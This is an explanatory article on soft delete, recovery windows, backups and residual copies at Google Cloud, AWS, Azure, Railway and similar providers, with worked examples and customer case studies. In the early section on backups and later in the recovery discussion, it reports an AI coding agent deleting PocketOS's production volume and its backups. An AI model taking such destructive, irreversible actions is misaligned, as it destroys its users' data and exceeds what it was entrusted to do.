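# Soft-delete and recovery windows for cloud projects, accounts and databases

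## What happens to cloud data after a delete command?

Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and databases that customers use over the internet. Customers control them through a web page or an API, which lets programs send commands to the provider. Because customers sometimes delete the wrong thing, many providers respond to a delete command by marking the data as deleted, hiding it and keeping it for a set time instead of erasing it immediately. This practice is called soft delete, and the time during which the customer can still restore what they deleted is called the recovery window. A window can cover a whole account, a project (the container in which a customer groups related resources), a single database or disk, or a backup. Some windows last two days, others last a month or two, and some products have none.

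A customer who deletes a cloud database by mistake can restore it with a command if the service has a recovery window and the window hasn't run out. Otherwise the deletion is permanent, meaning that the customer can no longer restore the data, though it may still exist somewhere. A customer can also end the window early with a purge command, which deletes the database permanently.

After a permanent deletion, the customer needs a backup, a separate copy made beforehand, to recover the data. Some backups are stored less separately than others. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a storage volume (a rented disk) belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the PocketOS founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Railway, which hosted the volume, kept its backups inside it, so the same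 command deleted the backups too.

Many backups are snapshots, copies of a disk or database as it stood at one moment. Restoring a snapshot loses any changes made after that moment. *Data Integrity*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, gives the example of a database export that takes 40 minutes, so restoring the latest one can lose up to 40 minutes of recent data. Point-in-time restore reduces this loss. The provider keeps a copy of the database and a log of every later change, then rebuilds the database by replaying the log up to a chosen moment, ideally the second before the mistake.

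Replication does not protect data against mistaken deletion, although customers sometimes assume it does. The provider keeps several live copies of the data, often in different data centres, and applies every change to all of them. This is good protection against a failed disk or a fire, but a deletion is also a change, so the system applies it to every copy, probably before anyone can step in. In February 2011, Gmail lost a significant amount of user data despite its redundancy. Google's engineers restored the mail from GTape, an offline backup system, and had more than 99% of it back before their estimated finishing time.

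### The states of a deleted resource

From the customer's side, a database or project on a service with soft delete is active, pending deletion, or permanently deleted. While deletion is pending, the resource is hidden and its recovery window is counting down. Restoring it makes it active again.

| Change of state | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Active to pending deletion | The customer sends a delete command, or the provider starts the deletion, for instance when a contract ends |
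| Pending deletion to restored | Someone with permission sends a restore command before the window closes |
| Pending deletion to permanently deleted | The window runs out, or someone sends a purge command |
| Active to permanently deleted | The service has no soft delete, or someone purges the resource directly |

Google's *Soft delete*, a rule for engineers who design the company's APIs, states that a soft-deleted resource should have two timestamps, one for when it was deleted and one for when the system will purge it. The resource no longer appears in ordinary lists, but a request for it by name still returns it, so a database missing from a customer's list may still exist. Designers choose the length of the recovery window. They may purge the resource automatically after a reasonable time (30 days is the example), let users set the date, or keep it indefinitely, but they should document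 their choice.

Google calls a purge "expunge". Guidance on it dates only from April 2026 and allows the command to work on active resources as well as soft-deleted ones. An API built that way can permanently delete an active resource with no recovery window, though Google requires services to put the command behind a separate permission.

Under Google's rule, nobody can create a new resource with the identifier of a soft-deleted one. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, does let a new storage account take a deleted account's name, but Microsoft's *Recover a deleted storage account* explains that the old account then can't be recovered. A panicking administrator might lose the old account this way by first creating a new one under the same name to get everything that depends on it working again.

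### Deleting a database and deleting inside one

These states apply only after the provider receives a command to delete a resource. For example, a small shop might keep its orders in a table on a rented database server. If an employee deletes the server through the provider's web page, that is resource deletion. The provider's system handles the command and can hide the server instead of destroying it.

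Now suppose the employee connects to the server and types `DROP TABLE orders`. The database software removes the table, as it would on any computer, while the server keeps running and appearing on the monthly bill. Because the deletion happened inside the database and the server itself was not deleted, the server's recovery window does not start and cannot bring the table back.

Wiping a volume by accident looks much the same to a customer as deleting it, but the chance of recovery can differ. In *Production Data Loss*, a thread on Railway's support forum, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume and losing all the production data. The reply was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, during which the customer gets a restoration link by email, but that a customer who had wiped the volume without deleting it could not recover the data.

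Backups alone do not guarantee recovery either, because a backup taken after the deletion does not contain the deleted data. In another Railway thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 had daily backups, but each restore produced an empty volume. Railway eventually found that the rows were gone before the oldest backup was taken, so every backup was a good copy of an empty database.

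### Google Cloud's deletion pipeline

Customers can't see what happens to their data after permanent deletion, but the provider's work continues for months. Google Cloud (2024) describes this work in four stages. Suppose a customer shuts down a whole project on 1 March.

A customer can request deletion of a single resource (such as a storage bucket), a project or an account. Shutting down a project requests deletion of everything under its project number. Deleting a Google account also deletes any project that belongs to no organisation and has no other owner. If a project outside an organisation has several owners, it remains until the last of them leaves. Google can also issue a deletion request itself, for example when its relationship with the customer ends.

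**Soft deletion.** Google aims to mark the data as deleted within 24 hours, so by 2 March. For a project, it broadcasts a suspension signal to every product that holds something under the project's number. Compute Engine, which runs virtual machines, suspends its operations for the project. The project's tables in Bigtable, one of Google's database services, enter an internal recovery period of up to 30 days. The signal doesn't destroy anything, and the owner can normally restore a whole project during this time. By 31 March at the latest, Google broadcasts another signal that triggers the actual deletion in the same products, and repeats it if any product does not acknowledge it.

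The recovery period lasts at most 30 days. Google lets each product decide whether to offer one and how long it lasts, provided that it fits the overall timetable. So a customer who deleted a single database, rather than a project, cannot assume that it will be recoverable for 30 days, or that it will have a recovery period.

**Logical deletion from active systems.** Most Google Cloud products do not immediately wipe deleted data from active systems, the live ones that serve customers. They mark the space as free, and new data eventually overwrites the old. This process is called garbage collection. In the common "mark-and-sweep" form, one pass marks what is still in use and another frees the rest. Bigtable, for example, keeps deleted entries next to live ones in an enormous table. Removing them requires compaction, which rewrites the table without them. Because this also rewrites all the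 data customers still want, it is resource-intensive, so Google schedules it at regular intervals. Google allows about two months from the deletion request, which is typically enough for two major garbage collection cycles. In the example, that period ends in late April or early May. Some of the data may be removed much earlier if a cycle is due.

**Expiry from backup systems.** Google takes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots of its live systems. It retires these snapshots on a fixed schedule rather than searching them for one customer's project. New snapshots exclude the deleted data, and later backups overwrite the old ones once they expire. Google designed this cycle to finish within six months (180 days) of the request, which is 28 August for our project.

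When Google retires a hard drive, staff overwrite it with zeros and verify the result. They crush or shred any drive they cannot erase.

The contract also sets a 180-day limit, but the period seems to start later. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* treats a deletion as an instruction to Google to erase the data once the customer can no longer recover it, and allows Google at most 180 days to do so. Read literally, this means copies of a project whose recovery window closes on 31 March could remain until 27 September, 210 days after the delete command, without any breach. For customers who leave Google altogether, the addendum more clearly allows a recovery period of up to 30 days, followed by up to 180 days for deletion. Either period can be longer where the law requires Google to store the data.

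Google last updated its account of the deletion pipeline in May 2024, and the version on its website in late July 2026 still had that date. Google warns there that its systems may change, and outsiders cannot check whether they have. The account's age is probably not a major concern, because the published design has changed little. Google Cloud (2018) gave the same four stages and the same figures of 24 hours, 30 days, two months and 180 days. In 2018 Google described the purpose of the recovery period as "to ensure" that there was time to recover data deleted by accident, and by 2024 it had softened this to "to help ensure". Google revises the contract more often and has already replaced the September 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* (2024), so anyone relying on the exact terms should read the current one.

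### Cryptographic erasure

Providers encrypt data before storing it, so they can delete it by destroying the key, which is faster than overwriting the data. The encrypted bytes may stay on disks and in backups for months, but nobody can read them without the key.

Google Cloud uses this method in Cloud Storage, its file storage service, whether Google or the customer supplied the key. Its advantage is that deletion can be complete before every block has been overwritten. The method also applies to backups. Google may destroy a key months before a backup containing the customer's data expires, which makes the data in that backup unrecoverable from that point.

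NIST, the US standards institute, set out the conditions in a July 2025 draft of its guidelines on wiping storage media. With strong encryption, the job of erasing a large disk shrinks to the job of erasing a key, which typically takes a fraction of a second. NIST thinks that for cloud storage this may be the only viable option open to the owner of the data, who cannot get at the physical disks. (Its word for erasure that defeats even a well-equipped laboratory is "purge", which has nothing to do with the command that ends a recovery window.)

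Erasing data by destroying its encryption key can fail in two ways. If the data was stored unencrypted before encryption was switched on, readable remnants may survive on the disk. The data can also be decrypted if any copy of the key remains, such as in a backup or with a third party. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a revision completed in September 2025, replaced the 2014 edition that Google's account still cites for its handling of old drives. According to NIST (2025), the final text also clarifies when externally managed keys are potentially acceptable.

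Destroying an encryption key makes any backup that depends on it unreadable, which helps someone who wants the data gone but harms someone who deleted it by mistake. Customers who manage their own keys can also lose data this way. If they have deleted both a storage account and the vault that held its keys, Microsoft tells them to restore the vault first. Providers often impose a waiting period before a key is destroyed so that customers can reverse a mistaken deletion.

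### Copies that the customer cannot reach

In the example of the project shut down on 1 March, the customer has no command to restore it from 31 March onward. Google may still hold some or all of the data for about five more months, until 28 August, or perhaps until late September on the contract's wording. A copy that remains after the customer can no longer restore it is called a residual copy.

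Customers can't simply retrieve the remaining copies, mostly because providers keep them for other purposes. Google's backups are snapshots of whole systems, kept so that Google can rebuild after a disaster, such as an outage that disables a data centre. Google describes restoring from them as slow and expensive. It also describes lazy deletion, a hidden layer that a provider can add underneath soft delete. Data that a customer's application deletes becomes inaccessible to that application at once, but the provider keeps it for up to a few weeks, mainly to guard against mistakes by its own developers and secondarily against mistakes by customers' developers. Google advises against a long lazy-deletion period in systems that guarantee to destroy deleted data within a reasonable time, and privacy law gives many companies reason to make that guarantee.

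The contract pulls in the same direction, and I think people overlook this part.

Once a customer has deleted data and can no longer recover it, Google Cloud's contract requires the company to treat the deletion as an instruction and carry it out as soon as is reasonably practicable. A customer who then asks support to restore a project is asking for data that they have legally instructed Google to destroy. The contract also makes customers responsible for backing up their own data.

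A customer can try to recover a deleted Azure storage account from the web portal for 14 days, but Microsoft calls this a best-effort attempt and does not guarantee it. If the account is missing from the portal's list of recoverable accounts, the customer cannot recover it. A customer planning for accidents should probably not rely on this option.

Providers sometimes try to recover deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that, after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's first messages indicated that it could not recover the database or any backups. More than 30 hours in, PocketOS's founder wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. But PocketOS was an unusual customer by then, because its founder had reached Railway's chief executive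 on social media within ten minutes and his account of the incident had gone viral.

Other customers have since asked for the same treatment. docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, had deleted a whole group of tables in a live database for a children's science education business. The customer cited a Railway blog post, which they said described offsite "disaster backups" that Railway keeps even for customers who haven't set up their own, and asked support to pass the case to its engineers instead of closing it. The request relied on Railway having done this once for another customer, not on any right to the copy.

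The backups in mycal2's case were empty, so Railway's staff reconstructed the records directly from the deleted data. They then apologised for earlier replies implying that the backups held the missing rows. Railway's first answer about PocketOS's database, by contrast, was too pessimistic, so a provider's first answer about whether data survives is weak evidence either way.

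## How long can a deleted cloud project or account be brought back, and does everything in it return?

Google lets customers restore a project within 30 days of deleting it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) allows 90 days for a closed account, and Microsoft allows up to 90 days for a cancelled Azure subscription. Railway, a much smaller provider, allows 48 hours for a deleted project. These periods apply when the customer does the deleting, and different rules apply when the provider suspends the customer's account. Even restoring a project in time may not bring back everything in it.

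An AWS account or Azure subscription is roughly equivalent to a Google Cloud project because each groups resources and has a bill attached. The rules below come mainly from Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, AWS's instructions for closing an account, Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* and Railway's *Changelog #0230*, which announced the 48-hour window in March 2025.

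| | Window | Who can restore | Notice | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud project | 30 days from shutdown | A project owner with the "undelete" permission | Email to the person who shut it down and to any listed technical contacts | Usage charges stop, but some may run to the end of the billing cycle |
| AWS account | 90 days from closure | The root user (the account's master login), or the management account if the account belongs to an organisation | Email to the root user's address | Old bills and long-term commitments stay payable; other charges restart on reopening |
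| Azure subscription | 30 to 90 days from cancellation | The owner, for pay-as-you-go; other customers must ask support | Confirmation in the web portal, then warnings before Microsoft deletes the data | None for keeping the data |
| Railway project | 48 hours from deletion | The account owner, through an emailed link or the project menu | Email with the restoration link | The announcement mentions none |

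The notices are a weak safeguard against mistaken deletion. Google emails the person who shut the project down, who already knows about it. It also emails the project's technical contacts, which is more useful because a colleague may realise that it was the wrong project, but this works only if someone has already filled in the contact list. AWS emails only the root user's address, which people may not check every day.

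### Conditions on the AWS, Azure and Railway windows

To reopen a closed AWS account, a customer must pay any outstanding balance within 30 days of closing it. AWS sends a bill the month after closure, so someone who closes an account on 15 January gets the bill at the start of February and has until about 14 February to pay. If they miss that date, they may be unable to reopen the account, even if the 90-day recovery period hasn't ended.

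Domains registered through AWS can also disappear well before day 90. AWS emails the customer daily for up to five days after closure and then suspends the domain. Depending on the registrar, AWS then either deletes the domain within 30 days or releases it to the registrar. A company that reopens its account on day 60 could get its servers back but not its domain.

To reopen a closed AWS account, the root user signs in and chooses "Reopen Account". AWS allows up to 24 hours for all services to start again. Until the account is reopened, the customer can see only old bills, account settings and the support pages. Copying any files out therefore requires reopening the account, which also restarts the charges.

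Microsoft's figures for Azure don't quite agree. According to its cancellation instructions as of April 2024, Microsoft waited 30 to 90 days before permanent deletion and automatically deleted the subscription itself at 90 days. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* gave a wider range for disabled subscriptions, 1 to 90 days depending on the type. In its contract, Microsoft commits to keeping a departing customer's data for 90 days, except after free trials, and to sending several notices before deleting it. A Microsoft employee also gave 90 days as the upper limit in September 2025, when answering Surabhi T.G (2025) in *Issues with Billing*. So 90 days is probably right for most paying customers, though it is safer to plan around 30.

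Microsoft recommends, but doesn't require, that Azure customers delete all their resources before cancelling a subscription. If they do and later reactivate it, the subscription will be nearly empty, unless the individual services have their own recovery windows. Asking Microsoft support to delete the subscription shortens the recovery window to seven days.

Railway introduced a 48-hour recovery window because customers kept asking for deleted projects back, and its staff could only sometimes restore them. Customers can now undo a deletion during that window or make it take effect immediately. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway employee explained that customers can restore a project from the bottom of the project menu or through a link emailed to the account owner. The employee also said that Railway keeps no snapshots after the 48 hours.

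Railway's 48-hour window covers a project but not the workspace that holds all of a customer's projects. In March 2026, a customer reported trying to delete one project and ending up with an almost empty account (simtransforma, *Accidental deletion of workspace/project*, 2026). Railway replied that the customer had deleted the whole workspace, which removes every project, service and volume in it and cancels the subscription, and that this was irreversible. The customer had asked for help within hours, or a day at most, so 48 hours would have been enough if the window had covered workspaces.

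### Restoring a Google Cloud project step by step

In the last section's example, the owner shut down a Google Cloud project on 1 March. The project stops working immediately, and its state changes from `ACTIVE` to `DELETE_REQUESTED`, Google's name for pending deletion. The owner can check the state with `gcloud projects describe`. Google's sample output for this command includes the project's creation date but not its final deletion date, so the owner should write down the day of the shutdown.

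On 12 March, the owner discovers that a customer website depended on the project. There are two ordinary ways to restore it:

- On the web page for managing resources, the owner opens "Resources pending deletion", ticks the project and confirms.
- On the command line, the owner types `gcloud projects undelete` followed by the project's ID or number.

Restoring a project from either the web page or the command line requires the `resourcemanager.projects.undelete` permission. The web page also requires permission to list and view projects, so an engineer without that permission might still be able to restore the project from the command line.

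The project now exists again, but the website may still be down. When the owner shut the project down, Google disconnected it from the billing account, and restoring the project does not reconnect it. The owner has to reconnect them manually, and may have to wait a few hours before Google accepts the link. The owner also has to restart some services manually.

Google says all the services in a restored project can take up to 36 hours to become fully functional, which for our owner means until about the night of 13 March. OAuth clients, the registrations that let an app sign people in with their Google accounts, can take one to three days. The website could therefore be up on 13 March with nobody able to log in until the 15th. If something still hasn't returned after that, Google tells customers to contact support.

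A customer who misses the window also loses the project's ID, because Google never lets anyone reuse it. Google's *Create, shut down, and restore projects* explains that an unpaid final bill can delay full deletion, but the customer still has only 30 days to restore the project.

### Why some data is gone before the 30 days are up

Our owner restored the project on day 11, with 19 days to spare. Google warns that Cloud Storage may delete a project's data after 7 days, so it could have deleted the website's images on 8 March. Pub/Sub, which passes messages between programs, may also delete its data early.

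The 30-day window applies only to the project itself. Each product inside it deletes data on its own schedule, so restoring the project brings back only what those products have not yet deleted. Recovering a resource also depends on the other resources it needs. A virtual machine might be restored intact but still be useless because it reads all its files from a storage bucket that no longer exists.

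In *Cloud storage bucket recovery after deleting a project*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer named Arine described a similar case. Arine had deleted a project whose resources seemed unused. Two weeks later, Arine's team found that many pictures had been coming from a Cloud Storage bucket in the project. Arine restored the project and attached a billing account. Some resources came back, but the bucket didn't.

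This comes from a user's forum post, and nobody from Google confirmed it in the thread. The only reply pointed to another discussion about restoring buckets, and Arine never reported whether that helped. Still, the report fits Google's published rules, since two weeks is within the project's recovery window and well past the seven days for storage. Arine had seen the warning that some resources might not return, but too late for it to help.

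Some deleted projects can be restored in full. Neo4j, a database company with its own cloud service, also gives customers 30 days to restore a project, and its *Delete and restore projects* says that no data is lost if they do. This is easier for Neo4j to promise because it mostly sells one kind of database, while Google has to coordinate many different products. Google's 30 days are less useful to customers, and it is safer to treat the window as a week if a project contains important files.

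### When the provider suspends the customer

Google keeps projects it suspends for violating its terms of service much longer than projects that customers delete themselves. When Google suspends a project, the workloads stop and the owner gets an email explaining how to appeal. Google Cloud marks the project for deletion only after nine months of suspension, and then takes about another 30 days to delete it. The long delay makes sense because an appeal would be pointless if the data were deleted before anyone decided it.

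If all of a project's owners have deleted their Google accounts, Google calls the project "orphaned" and immediately marks it for deletion, which starts the usual period of about 30 days. Exceptions include projects that belong to an organisation, have a linked billing account or show recent API activity. A paid, working production system should therefore be safe from automatic deletion, but an old archive that nobody pays for or uses may not be.

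Someone who wants an orphaned project back has to prove that it is theirs. They can't appeal, because Google hasn't accused anyone of a violation. Google's support staff first contact every registered owner and wait at least three business days, or 72 hours, after each attempt, up to a week in total. If an owner refuses, the request fails. If nobody replies, the requester must supply evidence such as billing details, proof of control over the company's domain or the names of resources inside the project. The wait alone could use up the seven days for which Cloud Storage may keep the files.

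Google doesn't specify how many days a bill can go unpaid before it removes resources. If a billing account remains invalid for a "protracted period", Google may remove some resources from its projects, and the customer can't recover them. In August 2025, Odunsi reported in *Billing restored but Compute Engine resources missing* paying off an overdue balance and then being unable to find the company's virtual machines. Someone replied on the forum that some resources might be unrecoverable even within the 30 days, while others might only need a manual restart. The thread doesn't show which had happened to Odunsi's machines.

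As of June 2026, AWS gave customers 30 days from suspension to get an account reinstated. It then closed the account and made the closure permanent 60 days later. The total of 90 days is the same as for an account the customer closes voluntarily, but it counts from the suspension. In April 2024, AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access* listed longer limits of 90 days before closure and 150 before termination, so a recovery plan written then and not updated could be wrong by two months.

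Azure also disables a subscription when its bill is overdue, its free credit expires or it reaches a spending limit. Once the customer pays, Microsoft may take up to 24 hours to reactivate it, and most resources resume by themselves. If Microsoft deletes a subscription for inactivity, the customer can't reactivate it. For customers in China, Microsoft deletes data 90 days after service ends for non-payment, according to the Azure help page *Resolve a past-due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*.

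Railway keeps data longer when a customer runs out of credit than when they delete it deliberately. Its support bot told elsamky that when credit reaches zero, Railway cancels the subscription and stops the workloads, but keeps the volume data for 60 days on its cheap Hobby plan. After a deliberate deletion, Railway keeps the data for 48 hours.

### The AWS account that came back after two weeks

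The best-documented recent test of these rules involved Abdelkader Boudih, a software developer who blogs as Seuros. (The 2024 loss at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, did not test them because its account and projects survived.) An AWS consultant had been paying Boudih's bills of about $200 a month but disappeared. On 10 July 2025, AWS asked Boudih to verify the account within five days.

Boudih describes the next two weeks in *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (2025). The verification form had expired by the time he contacted support on 14 July, and AWS sent a new one on the 20th. He submitted his documents on the 21st, AWS called them unreadable on the 22nd, and on the 23rd it terminated the account. He asked repeatedly whether his data still existed. On 29 July, support told him that AWS had terminated his resources because he hadn't completed verification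 in time.

This was wrong, or at least very misleading. Two days after Boudih published his story, an AWS employee named Tarus Balog emailed him and began pushing his case inside the company. AWS restored the account on 6 August. According to *AWS Restored My Account* (2025), Boudih's virtual machines had only been stopped (switched off with their disks intact) and restarted normally. His database was gone, but AWS still had a snapshot of it from 19 July, four days after the original verification deadline. He lost a few weeks of work, partly because his encryption keys weren't up to date.

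Balog said that AWS had linked Boudih's resources to the account of the person paying for them. When that person stopped paying, AWS's action against the payer also affected Boudih, and its engineers had to restore both sets of resources before separating them. Boudih also repeated an anonymous tip that a botched internal test had deleted his account, which he admitted he couldn't prove. Balog's explanation is better because it comes from a named employee who worked on the case.

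It is unclear whether AWS honoured its recovery window. AWS told reporters that it had warned of a possible suspension, according to Windows Central's *AWS Data Crisis*, and Boudih's own timeline includes a verification request with a deadline, so "without warning" is too strong. But warning a customer that an account may be suspended is different from warning that its data will be deleted. AWS described the suspension as standard procedure for accounts that fail verification. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* noted that AWS didn't explain the rapid termination that apparently followed.

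Boudih argued that he should have had the 90 days that AWS promises after closure. That promise describes accounts that customers close themselves, but he found no published exception for accounts that fail verification. Most of his data survived the 14 days between termination and restoration, well within both the 30 days for a suspended account and the 90 for a closed one. But he could not use that window, because support refused his request for temporary read-only access and then told him that there was nothing left to restore. Boudih credits Balog rather than publicity for the restoration, though Balog wrote to him because of the blog post.

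The delay caused harm that the restoration couldn't undo. A call centre with 60 remote workers asked Boudih to restore its systems from backups he held after water destroyed its server room, but the keys to decrypt them were in the suspended account.

### When Google suspended Railway

A much larger suspension happened in May 2026, this time with Railway as the customer. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account along with many others, and Google didn't contact individual customers beforehand. Railway's first alarm went off at 22:10 UTC on 19 May. Its engineers filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and also reached their account manager, and Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

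The nine months of suspension before deletion were more than enough here, since Railway had its account back seven minutes after the ticket. But restoring access didn't restore the services, and Railway needed almost eight more hours to get its platform working. Its virtual machines were still off and its disks were inaccessible. The first disk returned at 23:09 and the last at 23:54, but the network didn't work again until about 01:30. Customers could open Railway's dashboard from 02:55, and the remaining workloads recovered by roughly 06:14.

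Railway's report mentions no loss of customer data. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how likely it is to happen again.

Unlike Railway, its customers had no direct contact with Google. They also couldn't download their database backups during the outage, because that required Railway's dashboard or API, and both were down. Customers who kept a copy with another provider could have started moving elsewhere that night.

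## Which recovery windows cover databases, backups, stored files and encryption keys?

Each product has its own rule for restoring a single database, file or key, even within one company. Microsoft, for example, keeps a deleted Azure SQL database restorable for seven days by default. Soft delete for Cosmos DB, another Azure database, defaults to one day, according to Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)*. Microsoft's *Restore a deleted server in Azure Database for PostgreSQL flexible server* says that restoring a deleted PostgreSQL server often succeeds but isn't guaranteed.

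The table shows the defaults for eleven common products. The last three store encryption keys. The figures for those three and for Azure Storage date from 2025.

| Resource | Default window | Permitted range | On by default? | Do backups outlive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon RDS database | None | Same as the backup retention period, if the customer keeps automatic backups | No | Manual snapshots do; automatic backups only if the customer keeps them |
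| Google Cloud SQL database | 30 days, through a final backup | 1 to 365 days | On the web page; otherwise it depends on the database's settings | Only if the customer arranges it before or during deletion |
| Azure SQL database | 7 days | 1 to 35 days | Yes | Yes, unless someone deletes the server too |
| BigQuery table | 7 days | 2 to 7 days | Yes | Google holds the data for 7 more days |
| Snowflake table | 1 day | 0 to 90 days, or 0 to 1 on the cheapest edition | Yes | Snowflake holds most data for 7 more days |
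| Amazon S3 file | None | No limit, if the customer keeps old versions | No | Old versions stay until someone or some rule deletes them |
| Google Cloud Storage file | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | Yes | Only copies the customer has made elsewhere |
| Azure Storage file | 7 days | 1 to 365 days, or off | Only for accounts created on the web page | Only copies the customer has made elsewhere |
| AWS KMS key | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Yes | Yes, but nobody can read them |
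| Google Cloud KMS key | 30 days | 1 to 120 days | Yes | Yes, but nobody can read them |
| Azure Key Vault key | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Yes | Yes, but nobody can read them |

### Managed databases

A managed database is one that the provider runs and backs up for the customer. In Amazon RDS and Google Cloud SQL, the customer rents a database server called an instance and usually deletes the whole instance. In Azure SQL, several databases can share one "logical server", and the customer can delete either a database or the server.

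**Amazon RDS.** Since November 2018, AWS has let customers keep an instance's automatic backups after deleting the instance (*Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*, 2018). Customers who keep them can use point-in-time restore to recover the deleted database. The backups expire on the schedule that applied when the customer deleted the instance. With seven days' retention, a database deleted on 1 June has no automatic backups left after about 8 June.

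Customers can also take a final snapshot, a copy of the database made during deletion that never expires. AWS strongly suggests taking one even when the customer keeps the automatic backups. Snapshots the customer made manually before the deletion also survive.

AWS contradicts itself about what happens to automatic backups when a customer deletes a database without specifying whether to keep them. One AWS help article says that RDS keeps them for the configured period. But AWS's description of the delete command, as reproduced in Paws' *Delete Db Instance*, says that RDS deletes them with the instance and that they can't be recovered. Hannes, in *AWS RDS aurora cluster / instance*, encountered the deletion behavior. His company was deleting databases through HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool that manages cloud resources from configuration files, and he asked HashiCorp to add an option for keeping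 the backups. The command description is probably the better guide for anyone deleting by script, but stating the choice every time is safest.

RDS can take a final snapshot only while the instance is working normally. A customer can delete a failed instance only by skipping the snapshot. An engineer who deletes a broken database to rebuild it therefore needs an earlier snapshot or the automatic backups.

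AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* describes two other ways the data might survive. If the instance has read replicas (live copies that help answer queries) in the same region, RDS automatically makes each one an independent database. Replication doesn't usually protect against mistaken deletion, but it can here because the customer deleted the original instance rather than the data inside it. AWS support may also be able to recover an instance for up to six days after the deletion request, but AWS doesn't promise this and tells customers to contact it immediately.

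**Google Cloud SQL.** By default, deleting a Cloud SQL instance also deletes all its backups, including any the customer made manually. The main protection is a final backup, which is selected by default on the web page for deleting an instance. The customer can choose how long to keep it. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* gives 30 days as the default. A delete command sent by a program follows the instance's own settings, so Cloud SQL presumably takes a final backup only if someone has enabled it in those settings or requested it in the command.

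Customers can also set Cloud SQL in advance to keep an instance's ordinary backups after the instance is deleted. If the instance kept seven days of automatic backups, Google deletes one each day after the deletion, with the last going on the seventh day. Manual backups stay until someone deletes them or the project.

A customer who did none of this can still ask Google's support staff to recover the instance within four days, according to Google Cloud's *Delete instances*. This can work better than using the final backup. If Google succeeds, the instance returns with its old network addresses and all the backups it had when it was deleted. An instance rebuilt from a final backup may have a new address, so programs that connect to the old one will fail until someone updates them.

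Google's instructions now give a four-day grace period for recovering a deleted Cloud SQL database. Google Cloud confirms that customers can manage an instance's backups after deletion only if they chose to retain them or took a final one. xingl724 asked for help in *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention*. Someone replied that no official document mentioned a grace period but suggested trying support anyway. A four-day grace period would have ended five days before the question, and the last retained automatic backup would have expired two days before it.

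**Azure SQL** comes closest to a recycle bin. Microsoft backs up the changes in most databases about every ten minutes, and takes a final backup of them before deleting a database so that the newest data isn't lost. It keeps the backups for as long as it would for a running database. During that time, the customer can restore the database as it was when they deleted it or at an earlier moment. Customers can't turn off automatic backups, but they can shorten the retention period to one day. They can't lengthen it after the database is deleted.

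A customer can restore a deleted database only to the server that held it. Deleting the server normally deletes all its databases and their ordinary backups. Only long-term backups survive, and they are off by default.

According to Microsoft's *Restore-AzSqlServer*, a recovery window for deleted servers is in public preview. Servers more than two years old automatically get seven days. Newer ones get none until someone turns the feature on, so a company that has just moved its databases to Azure may be unprotected. Microsoft says elsewhere that a deleted server can't be restored, which is probably out of date for the older servers but still true for many newer ones.

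After restoring a server, the administrator has to restore its databases separately and then set up the firewall rules, private network connections and any customer-managed encryption keys again, according to Microsoft. The databases must still be within their own retention periods.

### The same mistake on Azure and Google Cloud

Suppose an employee at a shop deletes the orders database at noon on 1 June, mistaking it for a test copy. The employee uses the provider's web page, the shop has left every setting at its default, and the server on Azure or the project on Google Cloud still exists.

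At 1 p.m., an Azure customer can open the server's page, choose "Deleted databases" and restore the orders as they were at noon. The database may take a few minutes to appear in the list. Microsoft's *Restore a database from a backup in Azure SQL Database* says that most restores finish in less than 12 hours and that a large or busy database can take several hours. The customer can also choose an earlier time if someone had already damaged the orders that morning.

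On Google Cloud, the employee had to type the instance's name to confirm the deletion and left the final-backup box ticked. At 1 p.m. the shop can create a new instance from that final backup. It can also ask Google to recover the original instance, which would bring back the earlier backups too. Without Google's help, the shop can restore the database only as it was at deletion, because the earlier backups were deleted with the instance.

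By 21 June, 20 days later, the shop is now better off on Google Cloud, where the final backup has ten days left. Azure's seven-day window ended on 8 June, so the shop has nothing to restore from there.

The result on Google Cloud changes if a script deletes the instance and nobody has arranged a final backup. At 1 p.m. the shop can only ask Google's support staff for help, and by 21 June it has no way to recover the orders. On Azure it makes no difference whether a person or a script deletes the database. If the employee deletes a new Azure server instead of one database, the shop can't restore the orders even at 1 p.m., because it never turned on the preview or long-term backups.

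The RDS delete command must either name a final snapshot or explicitly skip it. This gives a careful person a chance to stop, but someone who copies the command from an old script may skip the snapshot without thinking.

### Time travel in analytical databases

Companies use analytical databases such as Snowflake and Google's BigQuery to run reports over large amounts of data. Both offer "time travel", which lets customers query a table as it stood at an earlier moment or restore a deleted one.

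BigQuery can do this because it doesn't overwrite data immediately. It stores each column of a table in blocks. When someone changes a value, BigQuery writes a new version of the affected block and keeps the old one. To restore a deleted table, the customer chooses a time before the deletion, and BigQuery copies the table as it was then into a new one. The drawback is that changing a single cell can mean storing an old copy of a whole block.

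Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe* gives the example of a customer who deletes 50 GiB out of 200 GiB of data. The customer can restore the deleted data directly for seven days. For the next seven days, the data is in "fail-safe" storage, where the customer can't query it and has to ask Google's support staff to restore it. The staff can recover only whole tables, as they were when the customer deleted them.

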